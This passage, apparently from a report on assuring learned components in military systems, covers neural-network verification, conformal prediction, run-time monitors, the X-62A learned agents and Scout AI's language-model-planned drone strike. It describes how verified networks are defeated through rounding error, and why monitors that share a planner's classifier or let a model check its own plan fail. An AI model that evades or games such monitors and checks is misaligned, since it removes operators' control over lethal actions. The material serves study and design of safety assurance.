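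The observer and the classifier can also work together. If the observer checks only the classifier's 29 alarms and makes errors independently of it, at the same rates as before, about 7.6 correct alarms and 0.1 false ones remain, which is far better than either achieves alone. But an observer who has seen the classifier's label may not judge independently. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites research showing that people accept automated recommendations more readily when they have less time. If the observer approves nine in ten alarms regardless of what the picture shows, 8.6 correct alarms and 17.8 false ones remain, so the share that is correct is still a third.

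A fair trial would therefore test the classifier, the observer, and the two working together on the same scenes, with the same time to decide and a realistic share of civilian traffic. Testers would also have to repeat the trial separately for clear weather, fog and camouflage, because a classifier that outperforms tired observers on a clear day may do worse than them in fog.

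## What can be proved about a trained network

Trials like these estimate how often a trained component is wrong. A maker who wants a guarantee might instead try to prove that the component is always right, as engineers sometimes do with hand-written software, and this is possible for some networks. A frozen network is a fixed function, so a program can analyze every input in a given range at once instead of testing them one by one.

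Aircraft collision avoidance is a good example because engineers have stored the same decision policy both as a table and as trained networks, and researchers have checked both.

### A table computed from probabilities

ACAS X is a family of systems from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, that advise pilots how to avoid an imminent collision, for example by climbing. Its engineers wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move and had a computer work out the best advice in advance, rather than writing the advice case by case, as *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* describes.

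The model divides possible encounters into a grid of states, such as combinations of relative height and vertical speed. A near collision has a large negative value, and giving advice has a small negative value because pilots stop trusting a system that keeps raising false alarms. The computer starts with the last moments of an encounter, when the outcome is almost certain, and works backwards. For each state and each possible advisory, it calculates a score, which is the average value of everything that could follow. In flight, the software finds the grid points around the present state, interpolates between their scores and picks the advisory with the highest score. Extra rules can adjust this choice.

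Suppose a near collision counts as −1,000 and an advisory as −1. In one state, the chance of a near collision is 0.5 per cent if the system stays silent and 0.1 per cent if it advises a climb:

silence: 0.005 × (−1,000) = −5

climb: −1 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = −2

The table's entry is therefore "climb". If both chances were ten times smaller, silence would score −0.5 and the climb −1.1, so the better choice would be to accept the small risk and avoid an alarm. The finished table is fixed and involves no training, but nobody wrote its entries or could read them all.

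### Checking the table

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, asked a stricter question than whether the advice is best on average. They worked out in which geometric configurations an advisory is safe under precisely stated assumptions, and used theorem-proving software to verify the answer. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of one such theorem. With the symbols slightly simplified, it is

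(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

L is a formula for the region in which the current advisory is safe. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test ?L, or skips this step. The aircraft then accelerates and flies on. The star means any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean every way those rounds could go. So if the encounter starts inside L, no sequence of permitted advisories ends in a collision.

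The assumptions include the pilot's reaction time. Suppose two aircraft at the same height will meet in 20 seconds, and safety requires 30 metres of vertical separation. A pilot who reacts after 5 seconds and climbs at 8 metres a second gains 15 × 8 = 120 metres. One who reacts after 17 seconds gains only 3 × 8 = 24 metres, which is less than the required 30. A theorem that assumes a five-second reaction is still true, but it doesn't apply to the second pilot.

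Jeannin and colleagues exhaustively compared their theorem with the table of scores in the version of ACAS X then under development. They proved parts of the table safe, but also found counterexamples in which the system's advice conflicted with the theorem. Such conflicts are unsurprising because the table is designed to maximise an average and allows small risks, and the system interpolates between grid points. The system's determinism allowed researchers to find and report the unsafe entries, but it did not make the advice safe.

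These models also had only one decision-maker. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game between two pilots, because each sees the situation differently and their manoeuvres may interfere. A proof for a military aircraft would also have to allow for an opponent trying to cause the collision.

### The same advice in 45 small networks

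ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs. Its table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) describes training a network to approximate the table, which cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. The training aimed to preserve the advisories' ranking as well as their scores, because a small error in a score matters only if it changes which advisory ranks first. In simulation, the network made the system safer and more efficient, possibly because its output varies smoothly between the table's grid points.

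A later version uses 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The system chooses a network according to the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network is tiny by current standards, with 300 internal nodes in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

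Testers had put ACAS Xu through 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered this insufficient, because a network accepts a continuous range of inputs and a fault could lie between any two tested points. They wrote a program of the same name to search the whole range.

### How the proof works

Each node in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero. Consider a network with one input x and two such nodes:

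a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), output y = a + b

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The proof begins by bounding each node. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. That bound is too loose to prove the requirement, so the program splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or positive, b is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, a is 0 and y is again at most 1. The requirement therefore holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. If the limit were 0.8 instead, the program would find a counterexample, such as x = 0.9.

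Splitting at all 300 nodes of an ACAS Xu network would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex delays splitting by treating the network as a set of linear equations and inequalities and letting nodes temporarily break the "replace negatives with zero" rule. It repairs the violations one by one, and splits a node into two cases only after repairing it five times. After splits on about 10 per cent of the nodes, tighter bounds often settled all the rest.

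### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues checked four requirements on many networks and six others on one network each. The table lists the more informative of the ten.

| Requirement | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
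| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | All | 0 | 0 |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With a large vertical separation after a weak left turn, it advises "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

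The 35 networks that ranked "clear of conflict" last did so because they were strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the requirement was at fault. The refutation in the last row, by contrast, revealed a real difference between the network and the table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the engineers planned to correct it by retraining.

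Even the successful proofs show only that the network gives a certain kind of advice in a certain kind of encounter, not that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with Jeannin's to close this gap. The proofs also assume that the five input numbers are correct. If a camera and a trained detector supplied the distance, all the difficulties with classifiers would apply to that number.

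### Larger networks in 2026

Reluplex took about ten days of computing in total for the searches that finished. In the 2026 edition of an annual contest for such programs, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of under two minutes for each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that they proved 139 requirements and refuted 47. The contest also included much larger networks that classify images. The table shows some results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

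| Network | Parameters | What may vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Broad ranges of distance, angle and speed | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| General image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Between one pixel and all 150,528 pixels of a known picture | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers of small pictures (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Pixels of a known picture | 127 | 33 | 40 |
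| Classifiers of indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | Camera position or angle | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Pixels of a known picture | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Proof is therefore possible for some networks with over 100 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as in an ACAS Xu network. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The traffic-sign networks are far smaller, and two of the three recognise more than 95 per cent of German signs, yet no tool proved any requirement about them. The proportions in the table are also weak evidence about ordinary pictures, because the people who supplied the problems often left out the easy ones.

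A better guide is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved that no small change would alter the label. Ladner and colleagues report results for a network trained to make such proofs easier, using pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Its ordinary accuracy was 83.5 per cent, and its certified accuracy was 66.0 per cent for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. Training the same design to withstand changes of 8/255 reduced ordinary accuracy to 57.2 per cent and certified accuracy to 35.5 per cent. A buyer would have to decide whether the proofs justified the loss in ordinary accuracy.

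The tools can also be wrong. The organisers penalised eight of the thirteen for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, though the winner had only one such penalty. On a set of problems about vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 requirements, while the winner reported 123. ACT may have done better, but a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed because the people who assembled the set had removed most pictures with counterexamples. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, received no penalties, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that others can inspect, which would make it matter less who or what wrote the tool.

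### Proofs and rounding

Most of these tools model the network with exact arithmetic, but the chip that runs it rounds after each step. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can make a proof false. They took pictures on which the tool MIPVerify had certified a network as robust, meaning that no change within a set limit would alter the label. They darkened each picture until the network only just passed, and used the tool to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label. Then they made random changes of less than a millionth of the brightness range until rounding error altered the label.

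They tried this on 64 pictures with five standard ways of carrying out the network's arithmetic and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of those. A picture could be safe with one method and unsafe with another, so the proof would have to specify the arithmetic the machine uses, just as a claim of determinism should refer to the program installed in it.

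An enemy on the ground could hardly exploit this through a camera. Ordinary cameras record 256 levels of brightness, and the steps between them are thousands of times larger than these changes. The pictures also had to lie almost exactly on the boundary. A dishonest supplier is a more realistic danger. Jia and Rinard also built a network that a second tool, CROWN, wrongly certified as robust, so a buyer who accepted outside networks on the strength of such a proof could be deceived.

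Jia and Rinard warn that proving slightly more than needed does not guarantee protection against rounding errors. A sounder approach is for the tool to allow for the worst possible rounding at every step, though this works only for a particular way of doing the arithmetic. Another is to restrict the network to coarse, evenly spaced numbers so that rounding errors disappear. Reluplex has the same weakness as MIPVerify. Its developers monitored the accumulated rounding error and restarted parts of the calculation when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. The 2026 contest checked counterexamples in one fixed software environment, and its organisers concede that borderline cases could still give different results in other environments.

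### No formula for an ambulance

Engineers could write down the ACAS Xu requirements because the inputs have a physical meaning. "Directly ahead" is a range of angles, and "near" is a range of distances. For a drone's classifier, the most important requirement might be that it never labels an ambulance as a military vehicle. To prove this, engineers would need a mathematical definition of which images show an ambulance, and they don't have one.

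Proofs about vision networks therefore start from known pictures and cover small changes to them. In the contest's problems about indoor objects, the camera might move by a hundredth of a millimetre, which a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers in 0.2 microseconds. A proof of this kind may be useful against an opponent who alters a few pixels, but a proof about a photograph of an ambulance from the front does not cover the same ambulance seen from behind. A network can also be provably robust but wrong. If it labels a photograph of an ambulance "launcher", a tool may prove that no small change will alter the label.

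Some researchers use a second trained network to describe a wider range of pictures. One set of problems in the contest joins a classifier of handwritten digits to a network that slants the digits, so that a proof covers every slant the second network can produce. Tools proved the requirement in 64 of these 72 problems and refuted it in the other 8. Another set uses a network that draws road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance. Replacing thousands of pixels with a handful of adjustable numbers makes the proof feasible, but the proof covers only pictures that the second network can draw. If that network never learned to draw an ambulance in snow, the proof has the same gap as a test set without one, and is more likely to give people false confidence.

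A hand-written program for recognising ambulances would be just as hard to prove correct, because its engineers would lack the same description. But engineers can prove that a rule-based planner never selects anything outside its library, and that a trained network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. The main factor is whether people can write down the requirement. Training still makes a proof harder to compute, as the unsettled problems in the contest show. Faster tools have already reduced that difficulty for small networks, but they cannot supply a missing requirement.

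### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses labelled examples in place of the missing description. The classifier returns a set of labels instead of one, and the method guarantees how often the set will contain the right label.

Suppose engineers have 999 labelled pictures that they did not use for training. For each, they calculate an error value, which is 1 minus the network's score for the correct label. They sort the values and take the 950th smallest as a limit, say 0.8. For a new picture, the classifier returns every label with a score of at least 0.2, which is 1 minus the limit. A vehicle that scores 0.55 for "lorry", 0.35 for "launcher" and 0.10 for "bus" gets the set {lorry, launcher}.

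If the new picture comes from the same source as the 999, its own error value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls within the first 950 is at least 95 per cent, and whenever it does, the set contains the correct label. In general, with n pictures and a permitted error rate α, engineers take the value at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and

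P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

This holds however bad the network is, because a poor network returns larger sets. A planner can then treat any set with more than one label as undecided and ask a person.

The method can also replace a proof about a range of inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, two tools in the contest, NNV and n2v, use conformal methods to obtain probabilistic guarantees, and NNV can handle larger networks this way than with its exact methods. But like the 3/n rule, these guarantees do not hold against an opponent who chooses the inputs.

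The 95 per cent is also an average over all pictures. If one vehicle in a hundred is an ambulance, the sets could leave out the correct label for every ambulance and still meet the guarantee. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating separately for each class, if they have enough pictures of each.

The method also assumes that the calibration pictures and the field pictures come from the same distribution, which is no longer true under distribution shift. If the two distributions differ by a total variation distance of d, the guarantee falls to 1 − α − d. This is the same measure used earlier for the gap between a digital twin and the sea. With d at 0.05, a 95 per cent guarantee falls to 90 per cent. Camouflage could push d close to 1, which would leave no guarantee.

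Suppose the drone that watched 1,000 vehicles treats a vehicle as military only if every label in its set is military. If engineers calibrated it on civilian vehicles like those on the road, it would wrongly treat at most 5 per cent of the 990 civilian vehicles, or about 50, as military. To lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, or about one vehicle, they would need at least 999 calibration pictures of civilian vehicles. To guarantee the same limit for ambulances alone, they would need at least 999 pictures of ambulances in conditions like those of the mission.

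## Fixed rules that check a learned system's actions

Engineers can limit what a network can make a machine do even if they cannot prove that the network will always be right. Usually, the learned system proposes an action, and a small program with written rules, called a run-time monitor, permits the action, blocks it or replaces it with a safer one. The network still makes as many mistakes, but the monitor should catch the ones its rules cover.

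BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) describes such a design for teams of drones. Fast reflexes avoid collisions, a tactical level reacts to events such as an unfamiliar radio signal, and a slower level replans the whole mission. The layer above these, which the British defence company calls governance, is a "deterministic layer that continually checks every proposed action against defined constraints". These include rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies and geofences, which are limits on where a machine may go. In the article's opening story, a drone team finds a target, picks a drone for the strike and then stops, because a person must make the next decision.

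In this article, a supplier describes its own approach without giving test results or explaining how the layer would evaluate each constraint, which is the hard part of the engineering. The story has no date or place and seems to be an illustration.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The design, known to engineers as the Simplex architecture, is older than current AI. According to Crenshaw (2008), "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes a system that switches between a controller engineers trust highly and one that performs better. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the reasoning using the task of sorting a list.

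In Sha's example, engineers have proved that a slow sorting program, bubble sort, is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They can still use the fast program if a small verified program supervises it. The supervisor lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, bubble sort does the sorting. Checking a million items takes 999,999 comparisons, whereas sorting them with bubble sort can take about 500 billion. The combined system always returns a correctly sorted list, even if a person does the fast program's job.

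It is easy to check whether a list is sorted, but Sha points out that a program often cannot tell whether a command to a physical machine is correct. A Simplex monitor therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the machine stable after the machine carried out the command. If not, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise it allows the complex controller's command without knowing whether it is correct, so an aircraft using Simplex may fly safely but to the wrong place.

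A machine can also be beyond recovery before anything has gone visibly wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has broken no rule against hitting walls, but it is going to. With speed v, maximum braking a and distance d to the wall, the car can still stop only if

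v² ≤ 2ad

A vehicle travelling at 100 miles an hour (44.7 metres a second) and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 125 metres to stop. A monitor has to make it brake at least that far from a wall, because a rule that only forbids hitting the wall would trigger too late.

Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by then had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle. Neither controller is a trained network, but the arrangement doesn't depend on what the complex controller is.

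### The F3269 standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns this design into requirements, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. ASTM is an international standards body. The standard calls the unproven part the complex function, which may be a neural network, commercial software with no usable development records, or a human pilot. Engineers surround it with four components that they have to build to a higher standard of evidence:

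- An input manager checks incoming data, for example by marking a compass heading above 360 degrees as invalid.
- A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the proposed commands, with set limits.
- One or more recovery functions supply a safe alternative.
- A switch ensures that exactly one source controls the aircraft at any time.

The limits come in pairs, with an outer bound that the aircraft must never cross and an inner threshold at which recovery starts. If the aircraft crosses the outer bound, the run-time assurance has failed by definition.

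The standard is also precise about where the protection applies. Let M be the set of states in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour, and R the set from which at least one recovery function works. Then

coverage = M ∩ R

Suppose the monitor can detect a dangerous descent at any height, but the recovery manoeuvre needs at least 150 metres to work. Below that, the monitor still detects the descent, but the manoeuvre cannot protect the aircraft. Designers have to calculate the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which both detection and recovery work, and ensure that nobody uses the system outside it. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides applying the standard's first edition to learned components, claims that the architecture keeps any surprises remaining in such a component from affecting safety, but this is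 true only within the system's coverage.

Run-time assurance is appealing largely because engineers can change the complex function without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the monitor's proof doesn't depend on how the complex function produces its proposals. This could save a lot of work for a manufacturer that retrains its network every week. However, ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function. An aircraft whose network keeps proposing dangerous turns would repeatedly have to recover from them.

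### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. While learning, it may try any action, including ones that would destroy a real machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to automatically compute a monitor, called a shield, from written safety rules and a simplified model of the surroundings.

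*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) distinguishes two forms of shield. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses. In the 2017 experiments, the shielded programs performed at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned better. But someone has to supply the shield with a model that shows, at least roughly, which actions are unsafe in which situations. If the model leaves out a sandbank, the shield won't stop a boat from running onto it.

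How well a shielded system performs also depends on when engineers add the shield. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that programs trained with a shield outperformed those that got one only after training. Suppose a boat trained without a shield learned to save time by cutting across shallow water. If engineers add a shield later, it will turn the boat away at the shallows, perhaps repeatedly, because the boat never learned another route. The boat will stay afloat but fail to complete its patrol. A maker that buys a trained network and then adds rules can expect some of this problem, and tests of the network alone don't reliably predict how it will perform with the shield.

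### Automatic rescue from a dive

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A computer then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as Hobbs and colleagues recount.

The computer was running the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the Air Force began installing in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if recovery began now, and compares that path with stored terrain data. When the predicted path, with a safety buffer, would touch the ground, the system starts the recovery. On the F-16 it uses only one recovery manoeuvre, so engineers could verify it beforehand, and pilots knew it from their training.

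The system's requirements were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots could turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. In 1995, researchers studied what counts as interference by having pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Under the resulting criterion, an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

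Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the F-16's collision avoidance system has saved a number of lives. This is stronger evidence for run-time monitors than simulation, although the system was monitoring a human pilot rather than a learned system and needed only flight measurements and a terrain map.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

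The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have put learned agents in control of the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 fighter. The agents learned to dogfight in billions of simulated runs and began live flights in late 2022. The first flights used simulated opponents and weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in these flights, but some differences from the simulations.

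Dogfights against crewed F-16s followed in 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots could disengage the AI but did not have to during the dogfights. If 1,200 miles an hour was the aircraft's closing speed, a head-on collision was about 1.1 seconds away at the nearest point. A human backup can hardly help in that time, so the pilots relied heavily on what engineers had built in and tested beforehand.

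The rules against overloading the airframe were a late addition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the early simulations, in which the agents consistently beat human pilots, had no such rules, and engineers added them before the live flights. An agent trained only to win would not learn to avoid a turn that would break a real aircraft's wings. The magazine also reports that the results of the live dogfights are classified, so outsiders can judge the safety record but not how well the agents fought within their limits.

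Other researchers have used the X-62A to test a more refined kind of monitor, which adjusts a command instead of replacing it. If a pilot asks for a turn of 10 degrees a second and only turns of up to 4 are safe, it outputs 4. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied such a filter to a network trained by reinforcement learning, in a simulation of the X-62A heading towards another aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) tested a filter in flight in September 2024. It completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. If those had been 14 random trials, the result would still allow a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. The case for the filter is mainly mathematical, and the flights check whether the real aircraft's behaviour matches the assumptions in the mathematics.

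A human flew the aircraft in the 2024 tests. A pilot trying to break the limits tests a filter harder than a network that works properly would. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a hypothetical flight test, similarly proposes testing the monitor with both a scripted controller and the network. But a network might fail in ways that neither a pilot nor a script would test.

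None of these flights tested a monitor under combat conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how a monitor would perform with poor information.

### Four conditions for a guarantee

A run-time monitor can guarantee that a machine will stay within a limit only if:

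1. a program can evaluate the rule;
2. the facts it uses are trustworthy;
3. it intervenes early enough;
4. a safe fallback exists.

Auto GCAS usually meets all four. For cases when it doesn't, its designers preferred no protection to a false sense of protection. One requirement is that the system not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A conscious pilot can still fly without the system, but an uncrewed aircraft with a failed monitor has only its learned controller, so its designers need another fallback.

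The monitor must also be separate from the system it checks, or the facts it uses cannot be trusted. Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple software. If both share memory, an error in the network's program could overwrite the limit that the monitor enforces.

### How early the monitor must act

Suppose an aircraft flies at 200 metres a second straight towards the edge of its permitted area. Three seconds pass between the moment the monitor detects the problem and the moment the aircraft starts to turn. In that time it covers

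3 × 200 = 600 metres

so the monitor needs a margin of at least 600 metres for the reaction alone. The aircraft then keeps approaching the edge until it has turned through 90 degrees. If its tightest turn has a radius of 800 metres, that takes up another 800. A monitor that checks once a second may detect the problem a second late, which adds up to 200 metres, and the position may be wrong by 50. The full margin is

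600 + 800 + 200 + 50 = 1,650 metres

A margin of that size can make a small area unusable. In a square with 4-kilometre sides, it would leave only a 700-metre square in the middle. This aircraft needs 1,600 metres to fly a circle, so the monitor would intervene continually.

Engineers can reduce the problem by calculating the margin in flight from the aircraft's current speed and heading, as Auto GCAS does, because an aircraft flying along the edge needs much less room than one flying toward it. Hobbs and colleagues point out, however, that the monitor then depends on an accurate prediction of the recovery, and longer predictions tend to be less accurate. F3269 requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery.

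### When stopping also costs lives

A ground vehicle's safe fallback is often to stop. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so engineers commonly have it circle in clear airspace, which is safe only while its fuel lasts.

For an attack, the obvious fallback is not to fire. If the target is a parked vehicle that threatens nobody at the moment, holding fire usually does little harm, because the commander can order the attack again once the doubt is resolved. Holding fire is more dangerous when the weapon is defending people, as at Dhahran, where 28 soldiers died after the Patriot battery did not fire.

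Suppose a ship's monitor must permit or block a shot at an approaching track that has a 90 per cent chance of being a missile. If it is, and the ship doesn't fire, ten sailors will die on average. If it isn't, it is a friendly fighter with a crew of two. In expected deaths:

block the shot: 0.9 × 10 = 9

permit the shot: 0.1 × 2 = 0.2

If the alternative to a missile is instead an airliner with 290 people on board, permitting the shot kills 29 people on average. So "when in doubt, hold fire" saves lives in one case and loses them in the other, even though the amount of doubt is the same. Adding up lives like this leaves out much that a commander must consider, but it shows that neither holding fire nor permitting the shot is a safe fallback. The monitor can still apply whichever rule people chose beforehand, but it cannot guarantee that nobody will die because of that rule.

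### Measured facts and classified facts

BAE lists geofences and rules of engagement together as constraints, but a program can't always check them in the same way. A monitor can check a geofence using a position, but it needs a classifier to check a rule of engagement that depends on whether a vehicle is military.

| Rule | Basis | What the monitor uses | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the permitted area | Measurement | Position and a map | Drifting position, badly drawn map |
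| Act only between two stated times | Measurement | Clock | Clock error, as at Dhahran |
| Keep enough fuel to return | Measurement | Fuel gauge and wind estimate | Faulty gauge, stronger headwind |
| Act only with a signed authorisation | Record | Digital signature on the order | A valid signature on a mistaken order |
| Stay 500 metres from listed hospitals | Measurement and record | Position and a list of coordinates | A hospital missing from the list |
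| Never attack a civilian object | Classification | A trained model's label | A civilian vehicle with a military label |
| Hold fire if people are near the target | Classification | A trained model's detections | People the model did not detect |

Measurements can also be wrong, but engineers can often bound the error and allow for it. If the position is accurate to within 50 metres, they move the limit inwards by 50 metres. They cannot add a similar margin to a label to correct for a classifier that labels a bus as a launcher. Raising the score threshold does not prevent the error if the wrong label still scores above it.

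A monitor works worst when it uses the same label as the planner. If the classifier mistakes a school bus for a launcher, the planner proposes an attack on a launcher, and the monitor approves it because launchers are permitted targets. The deterministic check runs on every action but catches none of the classifier's errors. A check that used a separately trained model or a different type of sensor would catch some of them, but it would still have an error rate rather than a fixed margin like the geofence's.

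Engineers can sometimes replace a fact that a classifier must infer with one that can be measured. An officer might examine an area and sign an order that permits attacks only inside it and only for the next ten minutes. The monitor then needs to check only the position, the time and the signature. The order still depends on the officer's judgement about civilians, which may be out of date by the ninth minute if a bus has driven in. Similarly, the list of hospitals protects buildings at known coordinates but not an ambulance on the road.

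### Fury and the blue truck

When a language model plans a mission, a monitor has to check a plan that the model composed from a spoken or written order. Scout AI (2026), a Californian start-up, publicly demonstrated such a system in February 2026. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes what appears to be the same demonstration. Someone entered a command into the company's software, Fury Orchestrator. A model with over 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models with about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on drones. The smaller models issued their own commands to the software controlling the machines. The ground vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones, and one of them destroyed an unarmed test truck with an explosive charge.

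New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes a system that reads a vehicle's technical documentation and composes instructions for its existing control software, whereas the older method was to write the possible courses of action into code beforehand. Fury does not replace the low-level code that keeps the vehicle stable. Because every plan has to become structured instructions, a monitor written in fixed code can inspect them before a vehicle receives them.

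Accounts of the human role differ. Scout AI's release states that the commander approves the plan before Fury executes it, and that a human operator stays "in the loop for supervision". Jacobs reports a strike without real-time human intervention, and Intelligence Community News' *Scout AI raises $100M Series A funding* includes the company's description of a "fully autonomous" mission. These accounts are compatible if a person approved the plan and then only watched. Even then, it would be unclear whether anyone confirmed that the drone had found the right truck.

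According to the release, Fury also enforces limits on timing, priorities, mission phases and "operational authorities". The release does not specify whether separate fixed code or the language model enforces them. The difference matters because a model that checks its own plan is not a Simplex monitor, since whatever made the plan wrong may also make the check wrong. Jacobs reports that the company estimates Fury needs at least another year of development before deployment. For a US Army programme, Scout AI has named another company, Edge Case Research, to validate Fury's safety case independently, and that review should ideally establish whether the code enforcing the limits is separate from the model.

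Even a well-separated monitor can pass a plan that the commander did not intend. *An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots* gives an example of the orders Fury accepts: "destroy the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield and send confirmation." Suppose the airfield is two kilometres wide. One blue truck is parked inside the fence, 500 metres east of the airfield's centre, and another is parked 500 metres beyond the eastern fence. The commander means the truck outside, but the model picks the one inside. The monitor permits the plan because both trucks are in the permitted area, the time is right, the drones have enough charge, and the plan carries the commander's signature.

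Whether the commander's approval should have caught this mistake depends on what the commander saw. If the plan repeated the words "blue truck 500 metres east of the airfield", it would have looked correct. A map with the chosen truck marked would have made the mistake obvious. Engineers could add a sensible rule that the planner must request clarification whenever more than one object fits the order, but the monitor could apply it only by counting blue trucks, which requires a classifier.

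According to Scout AI's release, Fury also adjusts the plan as the situation changes. If the commander's signature covers the exact plan, any change invalidates the signature, and the drones must wait for a new one, possibly over a poor radio link. If the signature covers only an area, a time and a type of target, the drones can adapt without waiting, but the model may switch to the other truck without anyone approving the change.

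## What military policy and the law of war require

A commander who signs an order specifying an area, a time and a type of target relies on the software to find the right target. The commander's ministry and the law of war (international humanitarian law) both limit such orders. The main American, British and international rules mostly concern whether people can foresee and limit what the weapon does, and none of them requires the software to be deterministic.

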